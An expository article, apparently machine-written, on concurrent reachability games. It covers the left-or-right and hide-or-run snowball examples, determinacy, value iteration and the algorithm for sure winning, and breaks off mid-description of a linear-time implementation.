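# Concurrent reachability games on graphs: who wins, and why the winner can be computed in polynomial time

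## The game: two players move at the same time on a graph

A concurrent reachability game is a two-player game on a finite graph. In each round, both players choose a move simultaneously, and the two moves together determine the next vertex or the probability of each possible next vertex. Player 1 wants the play to eventually reach a given target set of vertices, while Player 2 wants to keep it out of that set forever. The game is zero-sum, so any increase in one player's probability of winning lowers the other's by the same amount.

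Each player chooses a move without seeing the other's, so player 1 may do best to choose at random, as in rock-paper-scissors. The result can then depend on chance, so "player 1 wins" can mean that he reaches the target in every possible play, that he reaches it with probability 1, or that he can make the probability as close to 1 as he likes.

These games are a kind of stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, and a special case of the recursive games that Hugh Everett studied in 1957. Computer scientists later used them to model a system in an environment it does not control. De Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman (2007), in *Concurrent Reachability Games*, proved that an algorithm can find the states from which player 1 wins, in each of the three senses, in polynomial time. Computing the exact probability with which player 1 can win from an arbitrary state is harder, and researchers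 are still working on it. Asadi and Chatterjee (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, recently tightened the known bounds on the problem's difficulty.

### States, moves and transitions

A game has four components:

- a finite set S of states, the vertices of the graph;
- for each state, a non-empty finite set of moves for player 1 and another for player 2;
- a transition function, which assigns to each state s, each move i of player 1 and each move j of player 2 a probability P(t | s, i, j) for every state t, these probabilities adding up to 1;
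- a target set R of states.

If every pair of moves leads to exactly one next state, the transitions are deterministic. Otherwise they are probabilistic, and the next state can depend on chance even after both players have chosen their moves.

A play is an infinite sequence of states in which each step has positive probability under some pair of moves. A history is the part of a play up to and including the current state. Asadi and Chatterjee also include the players' moves in the history. This does not affect how high a probability player 1 can secure, because Everett showed that each player can come as close as desired to the best possible result by looking only at the current state.

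By convention, the target set is absorbing, meaning that a play that enters it never leaves. Any game can be put in this form by redirecting all transitions out of target states back into the target. This does not change who wins, because Player 1 has already won once the play reaches the target.

Two small snowball games are the standard examples. In left-or-right, player 1 stands outside a house and throws a snowball at one of two windows, while player 2 stands behind one of them. If player 1 picks player 2's window, the snowball hits her and the play enters the target state. Otherwise, they play another round.

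| State | Player 1's move | Player 2's move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| throwing | throw left | stand left | hit (target) |
| throwing | throw left | stand right | throwing |
| throwing | throw right | stand left | throwing |
| throwing | throw right | stand right | hit (target) |
| hit | only move | only move | hit |

In hide-or-run, player 1 crouches behind a small hill and wants to get home. Player 2 has a single snowball. In each round, player 1 hides or runs, and player 2 waits or throws. If he runs while she waits, he gets home. If he runs while she throws, he gets wet and loses. If she throws while he hides, her snowball is gone, and he walks home safely in the next round.

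| State | Player 1's move | Player 2's move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| hiding | hide | wait | hiding |
| hiding | hide | throw | safe |
| hiding | run | wait | home (target) |
| hiding | run | throw | wet |
| safe | only move | only move | home |
| home | only move | only move | home |
| wet | only move | only move | wet |

All transitions in both games are deterministic. Any uncertainty about the outcome has to come from the players.

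### Strategies

A player's strategy assigns to each history a probability distribution over the moves available in the current state. The strategy can depend on the whole past and randomise afresh in every round, and much of the theory is about how little of this freedom the players need.

A strategy is deterministic if it always puts probability 1 on a single move. It is memoryless if it depends only on the current state, and counting if it depends only on the current state and the number of rounds played. In left-or-right, "always throw left" is deterministic and memoryless. "Toss a coin in every round" is memoryless but random. "Throw left in odd rounds and right in even ones" is a deterministic counting strategy, and player 1 needs only one bit of memory to follow it. Other counting strategies need unlimited memory. To throw left with probability 1/(n + 1) in round n, for example, player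 1 must keep an exact count of the rounds, because the probability never repeats.

Once both players have fixed their strategies, π₁ and π₂, nothing remains open except chance. After a history h that ends in state s, the probability that the play moves to state t is the sum, over all pairs of moves i and j, of

π₁(i | h) · π₂(j | h) · P(t | s, i, j).

The probability of a history is the product of these step probabilities. The players move at the same time, so player 2's distribution may depend on the history so far but not on player 1's current move. The first two factors are multiplied because the players choose independently in this way. The probability of reaching the target is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the play is in R after n rounds. The limit exists because R is absorbing, so these probabilities never decrease.

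### Why player 1 needs a coin

Suppose that player 1 plays left-or-right with a deterministic strategy. Until he hits player 2, the only possible history is "throwing, throwing, throwing", of some length, so his strategy amounts to a fixed infinite list of windows, for example left, left, right, left and so on. For every such list, player 2 has a strategy of standing behind the other window in each round, and against it he always misses. A winning strategy must by definition succeed against all strategies of player 2, so no deterministic strategy is winning, however unlikely it may seem that she would choose exactly the right counter-list.

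Now suppose player 1 tosses a fair coin in every round to choose which window to aim at. If player 2 stands behind the left window with probability y, the probability of a hit is ½ · y + ½ · (1 − y) = ½, whatever y is. This holds in every round and after every history, so no strategy of hers changes the odds. She escapes n throws in a row with probability (½)ⁿ, which tends to 0, so player 1 eventually hits her with probability 1, after two rounds on average.

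A biased coin also works. If he throws left with probability x, strictly between 0 and 1, the chance of a hit in each round is at least the smaller of x and 1 − x, so her chance of escaping forever is still zero. A fair coin minimizes the expected number of rounds in the worst case.

De Alfaro and colleagues explain in two ways why the coin helps player 1. In the first, player 1 does all his randomising in advance, by drawing one deterministic strategy from a probability distribution over all of them. Player 2 can know the distribution, but she cannot tailor her play to the strategy he has drawn. The second explanation uses information theory. A fair choice between two windows creates one bit of information in each round, and because the players choose independently, player 2 cannot learn that bit before she makes her own choice.

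### Turn-based and one-player games

A game is turn-based if in every state at most one player has more than one move. Many models in computer science are turn-based. Players do not need to randomise in such games, because whoever chooses a move has no simultaneous choice by the opponent to guard against.

In a turn-based version of left-or-right, the outcome depends on who moves first. If player 1 throws first and player 2 sees the snowball before she picks a window, she escapes every time. If she picks first and he sees where she stands, he hits her with his first throw. When they move at the same time, he hits her with probability 1, but no number of rounds fixed in advance is certain to be enough. In the 1998 conference version of their paper, de Alfaro and colleagues called the turn-based model "naive" for this kind of reason: in realistic models of concurrency, a system and its environment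 act independently, without waiting to see what the other has done.

If one player has only a single move in every state, the game is a Markov decision process, the standard model of one decision-maker acting against chance. If neither player has a choice, it is a Markov chain. When player 1 commits to a memoryless strategy, player 2 faces a Markov decision process whose transition probabilities are the original ones averaged over player 1's choice of move. For example, in left-or-right, if player 1 chooses by flipping a fair coin, "stand left" and "stand right" both lead to "hit" with probability ½ and back to "throwing" with probability ½.

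### Three meanings of winning

Player 1 can win from a starting state s in three senses.

- Sure winning: player 1 has a strategy under which every possible play from s reaches the target, whatever player 2 does.
- Almost-sure winning: player 1 has a strategy that reaches the target from s with probability 1 against every strategy of player 2.
- Limit-sure winning: for every ε > 0, player 1 has a strategy that reaches the target from s with probability at least 1 − ε against every strategy of player 2.

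Sure winning implies almost-sure winning, which implies limit-sure winning, but neither converse holds. In left-or-right, player 1 wins almost surely from the throwing state but not surely, because he could miss forever, although the probability of that is zero.

Hide-or-run shows that the other two notions differ. Let player 1 run with some small probability q > 0 in each round. If player 2 never throws, he gets home with probability 1. If she plans to throw in round n, she hits him only if he hides for the first n − 1 rounds and runs in round n, which has probability (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ · q. This is at most q, so he gets home with probability at least 1 − q, and he can make q as small as he likes. No strategy guarantees that he gets home with probability 1. If he never runs, he never gets home against a player 2 who never throws. Otherwise, there is a first round in which he might run, and she can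 throw in that round and hit him with positive probability.

Game theorists summarise what player 1 can achieve in a single number, the value of the state:

v(s) = sup over π₁ of inf over π₂ of the probability of reaching R from s.

The infimum is the probability of reaching the target that a given strategy π₁ guarantees against every strategy of player 2. The supremum is the least upper bound of these guarantees over all strategies of player 1, and it may not be attained by any strategy. Limit-sure winning is therefore equivalent to having value 1. The hiding state has value 1, although no strategy achieves it.

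### One round as a matrix game

Much of the analysis goes round by round, and a single round is a matrix game. Player 1 chooses a row, player 2 chooses a column, and the entry where they cross is the payoff to player 1, which he wants to make large and she wants to make small. Here is left-or-right cut down to one round, with payoff 1 for a hit:

| | stand left | stand right |
|---|---|---|
| throw left | 1 | 0 |
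| throw right | 0 | 1 |

If each player must settle on a single move, the lower value is the largest payoff that player 1 can guarantee by fixing a row, here 0, and the upper value is the smallest payoff to which player 2 can limit him by fixing a column, here 1. The lower value never exceeds the upper one. The matrix above has no saddle point, which is an entry that is smallest in its row and largest in its column. HKUST's lecture notes *MATH4321 — Game Theory* contain a short proof that the two values are equal exactly when the matrix has such an entry.

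Randomising closes the gap. Let player 1 choose row i with probability xᵢ and player 2 choose column j with probability yⱼ, so that the expected payoff is the sum of xᵢ · aᵢⱼ · yⱼ over all entries aᵢⱼ of the matrix. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that, for every finite matrix,

max over x of min over y of the expected payoff = min over y of max over x of the expected payoff.

The common number is the value of the matrix game. In practice, player 1 loses nothing if player 2 learns his probabilities in advance, as long as she does not learn which move he draws.

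For two moves each, the value has a closed formula. Let the top row of the matrix be a, b and the bottom row c, d, and let player 1 choose the top row with probability x. He expects xa + (1 − x)c against the left column and xb + (1 − x)d against the right one. Without a saddle point his best x makes these equal, since otherwise player 2 would pick the column that is worse for him and he could gain by shifting some probability. Solving the equation gives

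x = (d − c)/(a + d − b − c), and value = (ad − bc)/(a + d − b − c).

For one round of left-or-right, both come out as ½.

The formula holds only if there is no saddle point, which for a 2×2 matrix means that both entries on one diagonal are larger than both entries on the other. For example, if the top row is 2, 1 and the bottom row is 0, 0, player 1 secures 1 by playing the top row. That entry is a saddle point, so the value is 1, but the formula would give 0. The first step is therefore to look for a saddle point, and if there is one, its entry is the value.

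In a game on a graph, the payoff of a round is the chance of winning from the next state, so the entries of each state's matrix are themselves values we have to find.

### Size of the game and running time

An algorithm for these games takes the transition table as input, and de Alfaro and colleagues measure the size of a game by the length of that table. This length is the number of successor states with positive probability, summed over every state and every pair of moves. In the tables above, left-or-right has size 5 and hide-or-run has size 7.

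This count treats every probability as one entry, however many digits it has. Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Henzinger (2012), in *Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Reachability and Safety Games*, also count the bits of each probability, which matters for computing values. The cruder measure is enough for the three kinds of winning, because the answers depend only on which transitions are possible. For example, changing a probability from 0.5 to 0.001 does not change any of the three sets of winning states.

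An algorithm runs in linear time if its number of steps is at most a constant times the size of the game, in quadratic time if it is at most a constant times the square of the size, and in polynomial time if it is at most a constant times some fixed power of the size. Doubling the size of the game doubles the linear bound and quadruples the quadratic one. A game with 1,000 states, ten moves for each player in every state, and deterministic transitions has a table with 100,000 entries. The square of that is ten billion, a number of steps that an ordinary computer can manage. Player 1 has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ deterministic memoryless strategies in this game, which is too many to try them all.

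The table can become too large when more than two players take part, because it needs an entry for every combination of moves. Twenty players with two moves each already require more than a million entries per state. As *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games* (2026) states, the table's size is exponential in the number of players who have a real choice in the same state, but stays polynomial if a constant bounds that number. A running time polynomial in the size of the game is therefore a weaker guarantee for many players than for two.

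### Fixed points of operations on sets

The algorithms for all three kinds of winning enlarge or shrink sets of states step by step until the sets stop changing. Let F be an operation that maps each set of states to a set of states. F is monotone if F(U) is contained in F(V) whenever U is contained in V. A fixed point of F is a set U with F(U) = U.

Every monotone operation F on the subsets of a finite set S has a least fixed point, which is contained in all the others. We can find it by starting from the empty set and applying F repeatedly. The empty set is contained in F(∅), so by monotonicity F(∅) is contained in F(F(∅)), and so on. Each application either adds at least one state or changes nothing, so the sets stop growing after at most |S| steps. They also stay inside every fixed point W, because W contains the empty set and F maps subsets of W to subsets of W. Starting from S and shrinking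 gives the greatest fixed point in the same way. The textbook *Games on Graphs* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023) presents this as the finite case of Kleene's fixed point theorem.

Let F(U) contain the target and every state from which some pair of moves can lead into U. In hide-or-run, applying F repeatedly from the empty set gives {home} at the first step, adds "hiding" and "safe" at the second, and adds nothing at the third. The result is the set of states from which the players could bring player 1 home if they cooperated. It excludes "wet" because no sequence of moves leads from there to home.

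For the opposite goal, let G(U) contain every state outside the target from which some pair of moves can keep the play in U. The iteration starts from all four states. The first step removes "home", and the second removes "safe", because its only successor is "home". The remaining set, {hiding, wet}, contains the states from which cooperating players could stay out of the target for ever. An iteration from the empty set would stop at once, because the empty set is also a fixed point of G. Goals of the form "eventually" use least fixed points, and goals of the form "for ever" use greatest ones.

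Each application of such an operation takes one pass over the transition table. At most |S| passes change anything, and |S| is no larger than the size of the game, so even a naive implementation runs in quadratic time. An algorithm can do the simplest of these computations in linear time by revisiting only the table entries that the last change affects.

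## Determinacy: in what sense the game has a winner

The value v(s) is the probability that player 1 can secure if he commits to a strategy first and player 2 chooses hers in full knowledge of it. If she has to commit first instead, the lowest probability to which she can hold him is

inf over π₂ of sup over π₁ of the probability of reaching R.

As with matrix games, the first number is the lower value of the state and the second is the upper value. The lower value never exceeds the upper one. If player 1 has a strategy that guarantees at least a, and player 2 has one that allows at most b, then the probability under these two strategies lies between a and b, so a ≤ b. Determinacy means that the lower and upper values are equal, so it makes no difference which player commits to a strategy first.

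Determinacy gives each state s a single value v(s). Player 1 can secure a probability v(s) of reaching the target, and player 2 can secure a probability 1 − v(s) of staying out of it, both up to any positive error. Without determinacy, a state could have a lower value of 0.3 and an upper value of 0.7, so that player 1 could not secure more than 0.3 and player 2 could not hold him below 0.7. With determinacy, each claim about the value can be proved by giving strategies. For example, if player 1 cannot secure more than 0.6, then for every ε > 0 player 2 has a strategy that holds him to at most 0.6 + ε.

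### Deterministic strategies leave a gap

Left-or-right is not determined if both players must use deterministic strategies. Player 2 can evade any fixed list of throws, so player 1 can guarantee only 0. Likewise, a deterministic strategy of player 2 is a fixed list of windows for as long as player 1 misses. If player 1 knows the list, he throws at the first window on it and hits her in round one, so the upper value is 1. The gap between the lower and upper values is therefore the largest possible, and neither player has a deterministic winning strategy.

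Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux (2021), in *Optimal strategies in concurrent reachability games*, recall a condition from their earlier work that rules out such gaps. It applies to the table of outcomes in each state, where rows are player 1's moves and columns are player 2's. For every set E of outcomes, some row must lie entirely inside E or some column must lie entirely outside it. If every state meets this condition and the transitions are deterministic, one of the players has a deterministic winning strategy, as in a turn-based game. Left-or-right fails the condition when E contains only "hit", because every row contains a miss and every column contains a hit.

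### From Shapley to Martin

Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, studied games with a payoff in every round and, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Stochastic game* explains, a positive probability of stopping at each step, whatever the players do. The values Φ(s) of the states satisfy one equation per state:

Φ(s) = val( a(s, i, j) + Σ over t of P(t | s, i, j) · Φ(t) ).

Here a(s, i, j) is the payoff of the round, and "val" is the value of the matrix game with these entries. The probabilities add up to less than 1 because the game may stop. *Stochastic Games* proves that the system has exactly one solution and that both players have optimal memoryless strategies.

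The solution is unique because the game can stop in every round. If it stops with probability at least q > 0 each round, then changing each number Φ(t) by at most d changes each matrix entry, and therefore the value of the matrix, by at most (1 − q)d. So if d is the largest difference between two solutions, d ≤ (1 − q)d, which means d = 0 and the solutions are equal. Discounting future payoffs by a constant factor has the same effect, so these games are also called discounted games.

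A reachability game may never end. In left-or-right, for example, player 1 can keep throwing left while player 2 keeps standing right. Everett's *Recursive Games*, presented at Princeton in 1955 and published in 1957, deals with games that pay only when the play enters an absorbing state. A reachability game is a recursive game that pays 1 in the target and 0 otherwise, including when the play goes on for ever. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Recursive game*, every finite zero-sum recursive game has a value, and for every positive error each player has a memoryless strategy that comes within that error of the value. Concurrent reachability games are therefore determined.

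Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved in the early 1980s that stochastic games have a value even without discounting. *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (Attia and Oliu-Barton, 2019) describes this value as the limit of the discounted values as the discount rate goes to 0. In 1998, Donald Martin proved determinacy for Blackwell games, in which two players choose moves simultaneously for infinitely many rounds and the payoff can depend on the whole play. His theorem covers every objective that is a Borel set, which includes practically any winning condition one would write down.

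Martin's theorem needs finite sets of moves. *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2024) notes that determinacy still holds if only one player has countably many moves in a state, but can fail if both do. In a standard example, which lasts a single round, each player names a whole number and player 1 reaches the target if his is larger. Whatever distribution he chooses, player 2 can name a number so large that his exceeds it with probability as close to 0 as she likes, so he cannot guarantee any positive probability of reaching the target. By the same reasoning, she cannot hold that probability below any bound less than 1.

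Martin's proof is also non-constructive, as de Alfaro and colleagues point out. It shows that good strategies exist but not how to find them. For reachability games, a more elementary proof also shows how to find them.

### The value as a least fixed point

The proof replaces each state by a matrix game and improves its entries step by step. Let u assign to every state a number between 0 and 1, as an estimate of player 1's chances from there. For a state s outside the target, form the matrix whose entry for moves i and j is the expected estimate after one round:

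Σ over t of P(t | s, i, j) · u(t).

Let B(u) be the new estimate that assigns the value of this matrix game to s and 1 to every target state. B is monotone because raising the entries of a matrix cannot lower its value, and continuous because changing every entry by at most d changes the value by at most d.

Value iteration starts with u₀, which is 1 on the target and 0 everywhere else, and repeatedly sets uₖ₊₁ = B(uₖ). As in the earlier argument for sets of states, monotonicity gives u₀ ≤ u₁ ≤ u₂ and so on, and no uₖ exceeds any fixed point of B. A growing set of states must stop growing after at most |S| steps, but these values can keep rising forever. Since they never exceed 1, they converge to a limit u\*. By continuity B(u\*) = u\*, and u\* is the least fixed point because every uₖ is bounded by every fixed point.

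It remains to show that u\* is both the lower and the upper value. Chatterjee and colleagues give player 1 a strategy that counts down the rounds from k. With j rounds left, he draws his move from an optimal distribution for the matrix built from uⱼ₋₁. This strategy reaches the target from s within k rounds with probability at least uₖ(s). For k = 0 this holds by definition. For larger k, the expected value of uₖ₋₁ after the first round is at least uₖ(s), whatever player 2 does, and by induction he reaches the target from the next state t in the remaining rounds with probability at least uₖ₋₁(t). For any ε > 0 he can choose k so large that uₖ is within ε of u\* in every state, so the lower value is at least u\*.

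Player 2 can keep the probability of reaching the target from s at or below u\*(s) by always drawing her move in each state from an optimal distribution for the matrix built from u\*. Whatever player 1 does, the expected value of u\* then never increases from one round to the next, so after n rounds it is at most u\*(s). Since u\* is 1 on the target and never negative, the probability that the play is in the target after n rounds is at most this expected value, and therefore at most u\*(s). This holds for every n, so the same bound holds for the probability of ever reaching the target.

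The lower value is therefore at least u\* and the upper value is at most u\*. The lower value cannot exceed the upper one, so both equal u\*, and the game has value v = u\*. The proof also gives player 2 a memoryless optimal strategy.

Player 1 cannot simply copy player 2's method. If in every round he plays optimally in the matrix built from v, the expected value of v never falls, but the play may stay forever in states of high value outside the target, in which case player 2 wins.

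### The two snowball games

In left-or-right, let x be the current estimate for the throwing state:

| | stand left | stand right |
|---|---|---|
| throw left | 1 | x |
| throw right | x | 1 |

For x < 1 there is no saddle point, and the formula for 2×2 matrices gives (1 − x²)/(2 − 2x) = (1 + x)/2. The value must therefore satisfy x = (1 + x)/2, whose only solution is x = 1. Starting from 0, the iteration produces ½, ¾, ⅞ and, after k steps, 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. A fair coin is optimal at every step, and this value is the probability of at least one hit in k throws.

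In hide-or-run, let x be the estimate for the hiding state. The safe state always leads home, so it can count as 1 from the start, which saves the iteration one step:

| | wait | throw |
|---|---|---|
| hide | x | 1 |
| run | 1 | 0 |

The formula now gives 1/(2 − x). The equation x = 1/(2 − x) is the same as (x − 1)² = 0, so again x = 1. The iteration from 0 produces ½, ⅔, ¾ and, in general, k/(k + 1) after k steps.

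| Steps k | left-or-right | hide-or-run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 7/8 | 3/4 |
| 10 | 1023/1024 | 10/11 |

Left-or-right takes 10 steps to come within a thousandth of its value, and hide-or-run takes 999. Some other games converge far more slowly than either.

In the countdown strategy for hide-or-run, player 1 runs with the optimal probability, 1/(k + 1), when k rounds are left. In a game of k rounds, he therefore runs in the first round with probability 1/(k + 1) and, if he is still hiding, in the second with probability 1/k and in the last with probability ½. This amounts to drawing one of k + 1 equally likely plans: run in round 1, run in round 2, and so on up to round k, or do not run at all. If player 2 throws in round j, she defeats only the plan to run in that round, and if she never throws, she defeats only the plan not to run. Either way, player 1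 gets home with probability k/(k + 1).

Both equations have a single solution, but in general the value is only the least of several. Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger (2025), in *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games*, use a variant in which player 1 may slip. If he runs while player 2 waits, he gets home, stays where he is or gets wet, each with probability ⅓:

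| | wait | throw |
|---|---|---|
| hide | x | 1 |
| run | (1 + x)/3 | 0 |

For x below ½, the value of this matrix is (1 + x)/(4 − 2x), which is larger than x. For x from ½ to 1, hiding against waiting is a saddle point and the value is x itself, so every number in that range solves the equation. The value of the game is ½, because if player 2 always waits, player 1 is as likely to get wet as to get home. An iteration that started from 1 would stay at 1 and never reach ½.

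### Good strategies for player 1

In hide-or-run, the limiting matrix, with x = 1, has the row (1, 1) for hiding and the row (1, 0) for running. Player 1's only optimal choice in this matrix is to hide with certainty, because if he runs with probability q and player 2 throws, he gets only 1 − q. But if he always hides and she always waits, he never gets home. This fits the earlier finding that no strategy of his attains the value of 1.

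A strategy that is optimal in the limiting matrix can also fail in the game, even when the game has an optimal strategy. In left-or-right, every entry of that matrix is 1, so always throwing left is optimal in the matrix, but player 2 can escape forever by always standing right. Choosing left or right by a fair coin toss is also optimal in the matrix, and it reaches the target.

The countdown strategy avoids the problem, but it requires player 1 to keep track of the rounds. He doesn't need to, because for every ε > 0 he has a memoryless strategy that guarantees at least v(s) − ε from every state s. Everett proved this by induction on the number of states, and de Alfaro and colleagues also credit P. R. Kumar and T. H. Shiau (1981) and Piercesare Secchi (1997). Another proof starts by discounting the game, so that reaching the target in k steps is worth αᵏ for some α below 1. The discounted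 game has optimal memoryless strategies, and the proof uses power series with fractional exponents to analyse how they behave as α approaches 1.

Chatterjee and colleagues found a proof that uses only value iteration and basic facts about Markov decision processes. They call a memoryless strategy of player 1 proper if, against every strategy of player 2, the play reaches with probability 1 either the target or a state of value 0. If a proper strategy is optimal in the matrices built from some uₖ, the expected value of uₖ never falls during the play. Since the play almost surely reaches either the target, where uₖ is 1, or a state where uₖ is 0, the probability of reaching the target from the initial state s is at least uₖ(s).

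The difficulty is finding a strategy that is both proper and optimal in the matrices. Their example is a game in which only player 1 has a choice. In state A, he can move to B, where he wins with probability ½ and loses otherwise, or to C, which leads back to A. All three states have value ½, so both moves are optimal in the matrix at A, but always moving to C is not proper, because the play then alternates between A and C forever.

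We can tell the two moves from A apart by the order in which the states reach their final numbers. B reaches ½ in the first step of the iteration, A in the second and C in the third. C is still at 0 when A reaches ½, so moving to B is the only optimal choice at that step.

The general construction follows the same rule. After k steps of the iteration, player 1 finds the first step at which each state reached its current number, and in that state he plays the distribution that was optimal at that step. Whatever player 2 does, the play then either has a positive probability of entering a state with a higher number, or is certain to enter a state that has the same number and reached it earlier. Suppose player 2 could confine the play to a set of states outside the target, all of positive value. Among the states in this set with the highest number, take one that reached it first. From there the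 play would leave the set with positive probability, a contradiction. The strategy is therefore proper once k is large enough for every state of positive value to have a positive number. In hide-or-run, player 1 runs with probability 1/(k + 1) in every round, which guarantees k/(k + 1), the same as the countdown.

### Where player 1 has an optimal strategy

Bordais and colleagues determined exactly which states allow player 1 to attain the value. Their criterion starts with the distributions that are optimal in the matrix built from v. Against such a distribution, some of player 2's moves hold player 1 to exactly v(s), and the others give him more. The distribution is progressive if, against each move that holds him to v(s), play has a positive probability of getting closer to the target. It is risky if one of these moves can lead to a state from which he has no optimal strategy.

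The procedure that finds the states repeats two steps:

1. Starting from the target, add every state that has a progressive distribution, where "closer" means entering a state added earlier, and no risk of entering a state already marked as bad. Add all states of value 0, where any strategy is optimal.
2. Mark every state that is left over as bad, and start again with the longer list of bad states.

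The list of bad states starts empty, and the procedure ends when the list stops growing, after at most |S| repetitions. In left-or-right, the fair coin is progressive, so the throwing state is good. In hide-or-run, always hiding is the only candidate, and it makes no progress if player 2 waits, so the hiding state is bad. Suppose the game also has a state from which the play goes home or to the hiding state with probability ½ each. The first pass accepts this state because the play may get home at once, but the second pass rejects it because the play may also reach the hiding state, which is now on the list.

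The states that end up bad are exactly those from which player 1 has no optimal strategy. Bordais and colleagues also prove that for every ε > 0, player 1 has a single memoryless strategy that is optimal from all other states and within ε of the value from the bad ones. This strengthens Everett's theorem, which guaranteed only a strategy within ε of the value. However, the procedure needs the exact values, so they compute the set of bad states with a decision method for formulas about real numbers, which takes much more computation than the algorithms for the three kinds of winning.

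Grobelna and colleagues write that in the slippery variant of hide-or-run, player 1 can only approach the value of ½, by the same argument as in the original game. By the criterion, however, he can attain it. At x = ½, running with probability ¼ is optimal in the matrix, since it yields ½ if player 2 waits and ¾ if she throws. Only waiting holds him to ½, and he may get home when she waits, so the distribution is progressive.

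If player 1 runs with probability ¼ in every round, the game ends with probability 1. He gets home with probability ½ if it ends in a round in which player 2 waits, and with probability ¾ if it ends because she throws. He therefore attains ½ exactly. The argument from the original game does not carry over, because the value there was 1 and any risk of being hit kept his probability of winning below 1.

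Bordais and colleagues characterise the tables of outcomes for which player 1 always has an optimal strategy if every state of the game uses one of them, and they prove that a program can recognise such tables. These tables include all those that pass the row-or-column test for deterministic strategies, including those in which only one player has a choice. This recovers the known result that player 1 always has an optimal memoryless strategy in a turn-based game.

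Much of this depends on the graph being finite. Bordais and colleagues give an example with infinitely many states in which player 1 has an optimal strategy but no memoryless optimal strategy. Kiefer and colleagues construct a turn-based game with infinitely many moves for player 2 in which player 1 can win with probability 1 from every state. But if player 1's strategy uses only a round counter and finite memory, player 2 can make his probability of winning arbitrarily close to 0.

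### A winner in each of the three senses

The equality of lower and upper value is a statement about numbers. De Alfaro and colleagues prove a second kind of determinacy, for sure, almost-sure and limit-sure winning. In each of these senses and from each state, either player 1 has a winning strategy or player 2 has a spoiling one, and never both. (For limit-sure winning, player 1 has a family of strategies, one for each ε.) A spoiling strategy must do the following against every strategy of player 1:

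- for sure winning, leave at least one possible play that never reaches the target;
- for almost-sure winning, keep the probability of reaching the target below 1;
- for limit-sure winning, keep that probability at or below 1 − q, for some fixed q > 0.

A spoiling strategy for player 2 is a single strategy that works against every strategy of player 1. If player 2 has one, player 1 cannot have a winning strategy, since the two could be played against each other. It is harder to show that one of the two always exists. If player 1 has no winning strategy, each of his strategies fails against some strategy of player 2, but possibly a different one each time.

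For limit-sure winning, the fixed-point proof shows that a spoiling strategy exists. Player 2's optimal memoryless strategy limits player 1's probability of winning from each state s to at most v(s). Since there are finitely many states, the values below 1 have a maximum, and q can be 1 minus that maximum.

The other two senses need separate arguments, because the value does not settle them. The throwing and hiding states both have value 1, but the winner can differ:

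| State | Sure | Almost-sure | Limit-sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| throwing | player 2 | player 1 | player 1 |
| hiding | player 2 | player 2 | player 1 |
| safe | player 1 | player 1 | player 1 |
| wet | player 2 | player 2 | player 2 |

Player 2's spoiling strategies sometimes have to randomise as well. In the throwing state, she can prevent a sure win by tossing a coin to choose her window, because wherever player 1 throws, a play in which he always misses remains possible. No deterministic strategy works for her, because player 1 has a strategy against each one that hits her in the first round. In the hiding state, she can prevent an almost-sure win only if she has a positive probability of throwing in each round and a positive probability of never throwing at all.

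## Winning with certainty

Let Sure(R) be the set of states from which player 1 wins surely, meaning that he can make every possible play reach the target. To compute it, de Alfaro and colleagues begin with a single round and ask from which states player 1 can be certain that the next state lies in a given set U. These states form the set

Pre₁(U) = { s : at s, player 1 has a move i such that, for every move j of player 2, every state t with P(t | s, i, j) > 0 lies in U }.

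A move i counts only if every possible successor lies in U, whichever move player 2 chooses and however small the successor's probability.

In hide-or-run, let U = {home, safe}. The safe state belongs to Pre₁(U), because it leads only to home. The hiding state does not belong to Pre₁(U), because the play stays there if player 1 hides and player 2 waits, and it goes to "wet" if he runs and she throws. The earlier operation F did include the hiding state, because F includes every state from which at least one pair of moves leads into U, even if player 2 would have to help.

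### The algorithm and why it is correct

The algorithm starts from the target and works backwards:

1. Set U₀ = R.
2. For k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, set Uₖ₊₁ = Uₖ ∪ Pre₁(Uₖ).
3. Stop as soon as Uₖ₊₁ = Uₖ, and return Uₖ.

In hide-or-run, U₀ is {home} and U₁ is {home, safe}. The next step adds nothing, so Sure(R) = {home, safe}.

Pre₁ is monotone, so this computes a least fixed point, the smallest set U that contains both R and Pre₁(U). We need the smallest such set because the set of all states also has this property.

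Let the rank of a state be the smallest k for which Uₖ contains it. Target states have rank 0, and states that belong to no Uₖ have no rank. Every step except the last adds at least one state, so no rank exceeds the number of states outside the target.

Player 1 wins surely from every state that has a rank. At a state of rank k ≥ 1, he has a move that is certain to lead into Uₖ₋₁, since otherwise the algorithm would not have added the state at step k. If he always plays such a move, the rank falls by at least one in every round, regardless of player 2's moves and the random outcomes. Every play therefore reaches the target within k rounds. His strategy is deterministic and memoryless.

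Player 1 cannot be certain of winning any faster. At a state of rank k, each of his moves has some possible outcome outside Uₖ₋₂, so the rank may fall by only one per round. Therefore, whenever player 1 can be certain of reaching the target, he can be certain of reaching it within a fixed number of rounds, at most the number of states.

Player 1 does not win surely from any other state. Let U be the set that the algorithm returns, and let s be a state outside it. Then s is not in Pre₁(U), because otherwise the algorithm would have continued. So for each move i of player 1, player 2 has some move j after which the play may go to a state outside U. She does not know i, but she can choose uniformly at random among all her moves. Whatever player 1 does, she then chooses a suitable j with positive probability, so the next state lies outside U with positive probability. The same holds in every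 later round, so there is a possible play that never enters U and never reaches the target.

### Linear time with counters

A literal implementation of the three steps scans the whole transition table on every pass. If the states form a chain in which each leads only to the next, it adds one state per pass. For the game described earlier, with 1,000 states and 100,000 table entries, this could take 100 million operations.

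A better implementation looks at each entry only once. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, whose logic for systems of several agents uses this notion of winning, trace the linear-time method to a 1980 paper by Catriel Beeri. It needs three data structures:

- for each state, a list of the table entries that lead to it;
- for each state s outside the target and each move i of player 1, a counter of the outcomes of i not yet known to be winning;
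- a queue of winning states still to be processed, which at first holds the target states.

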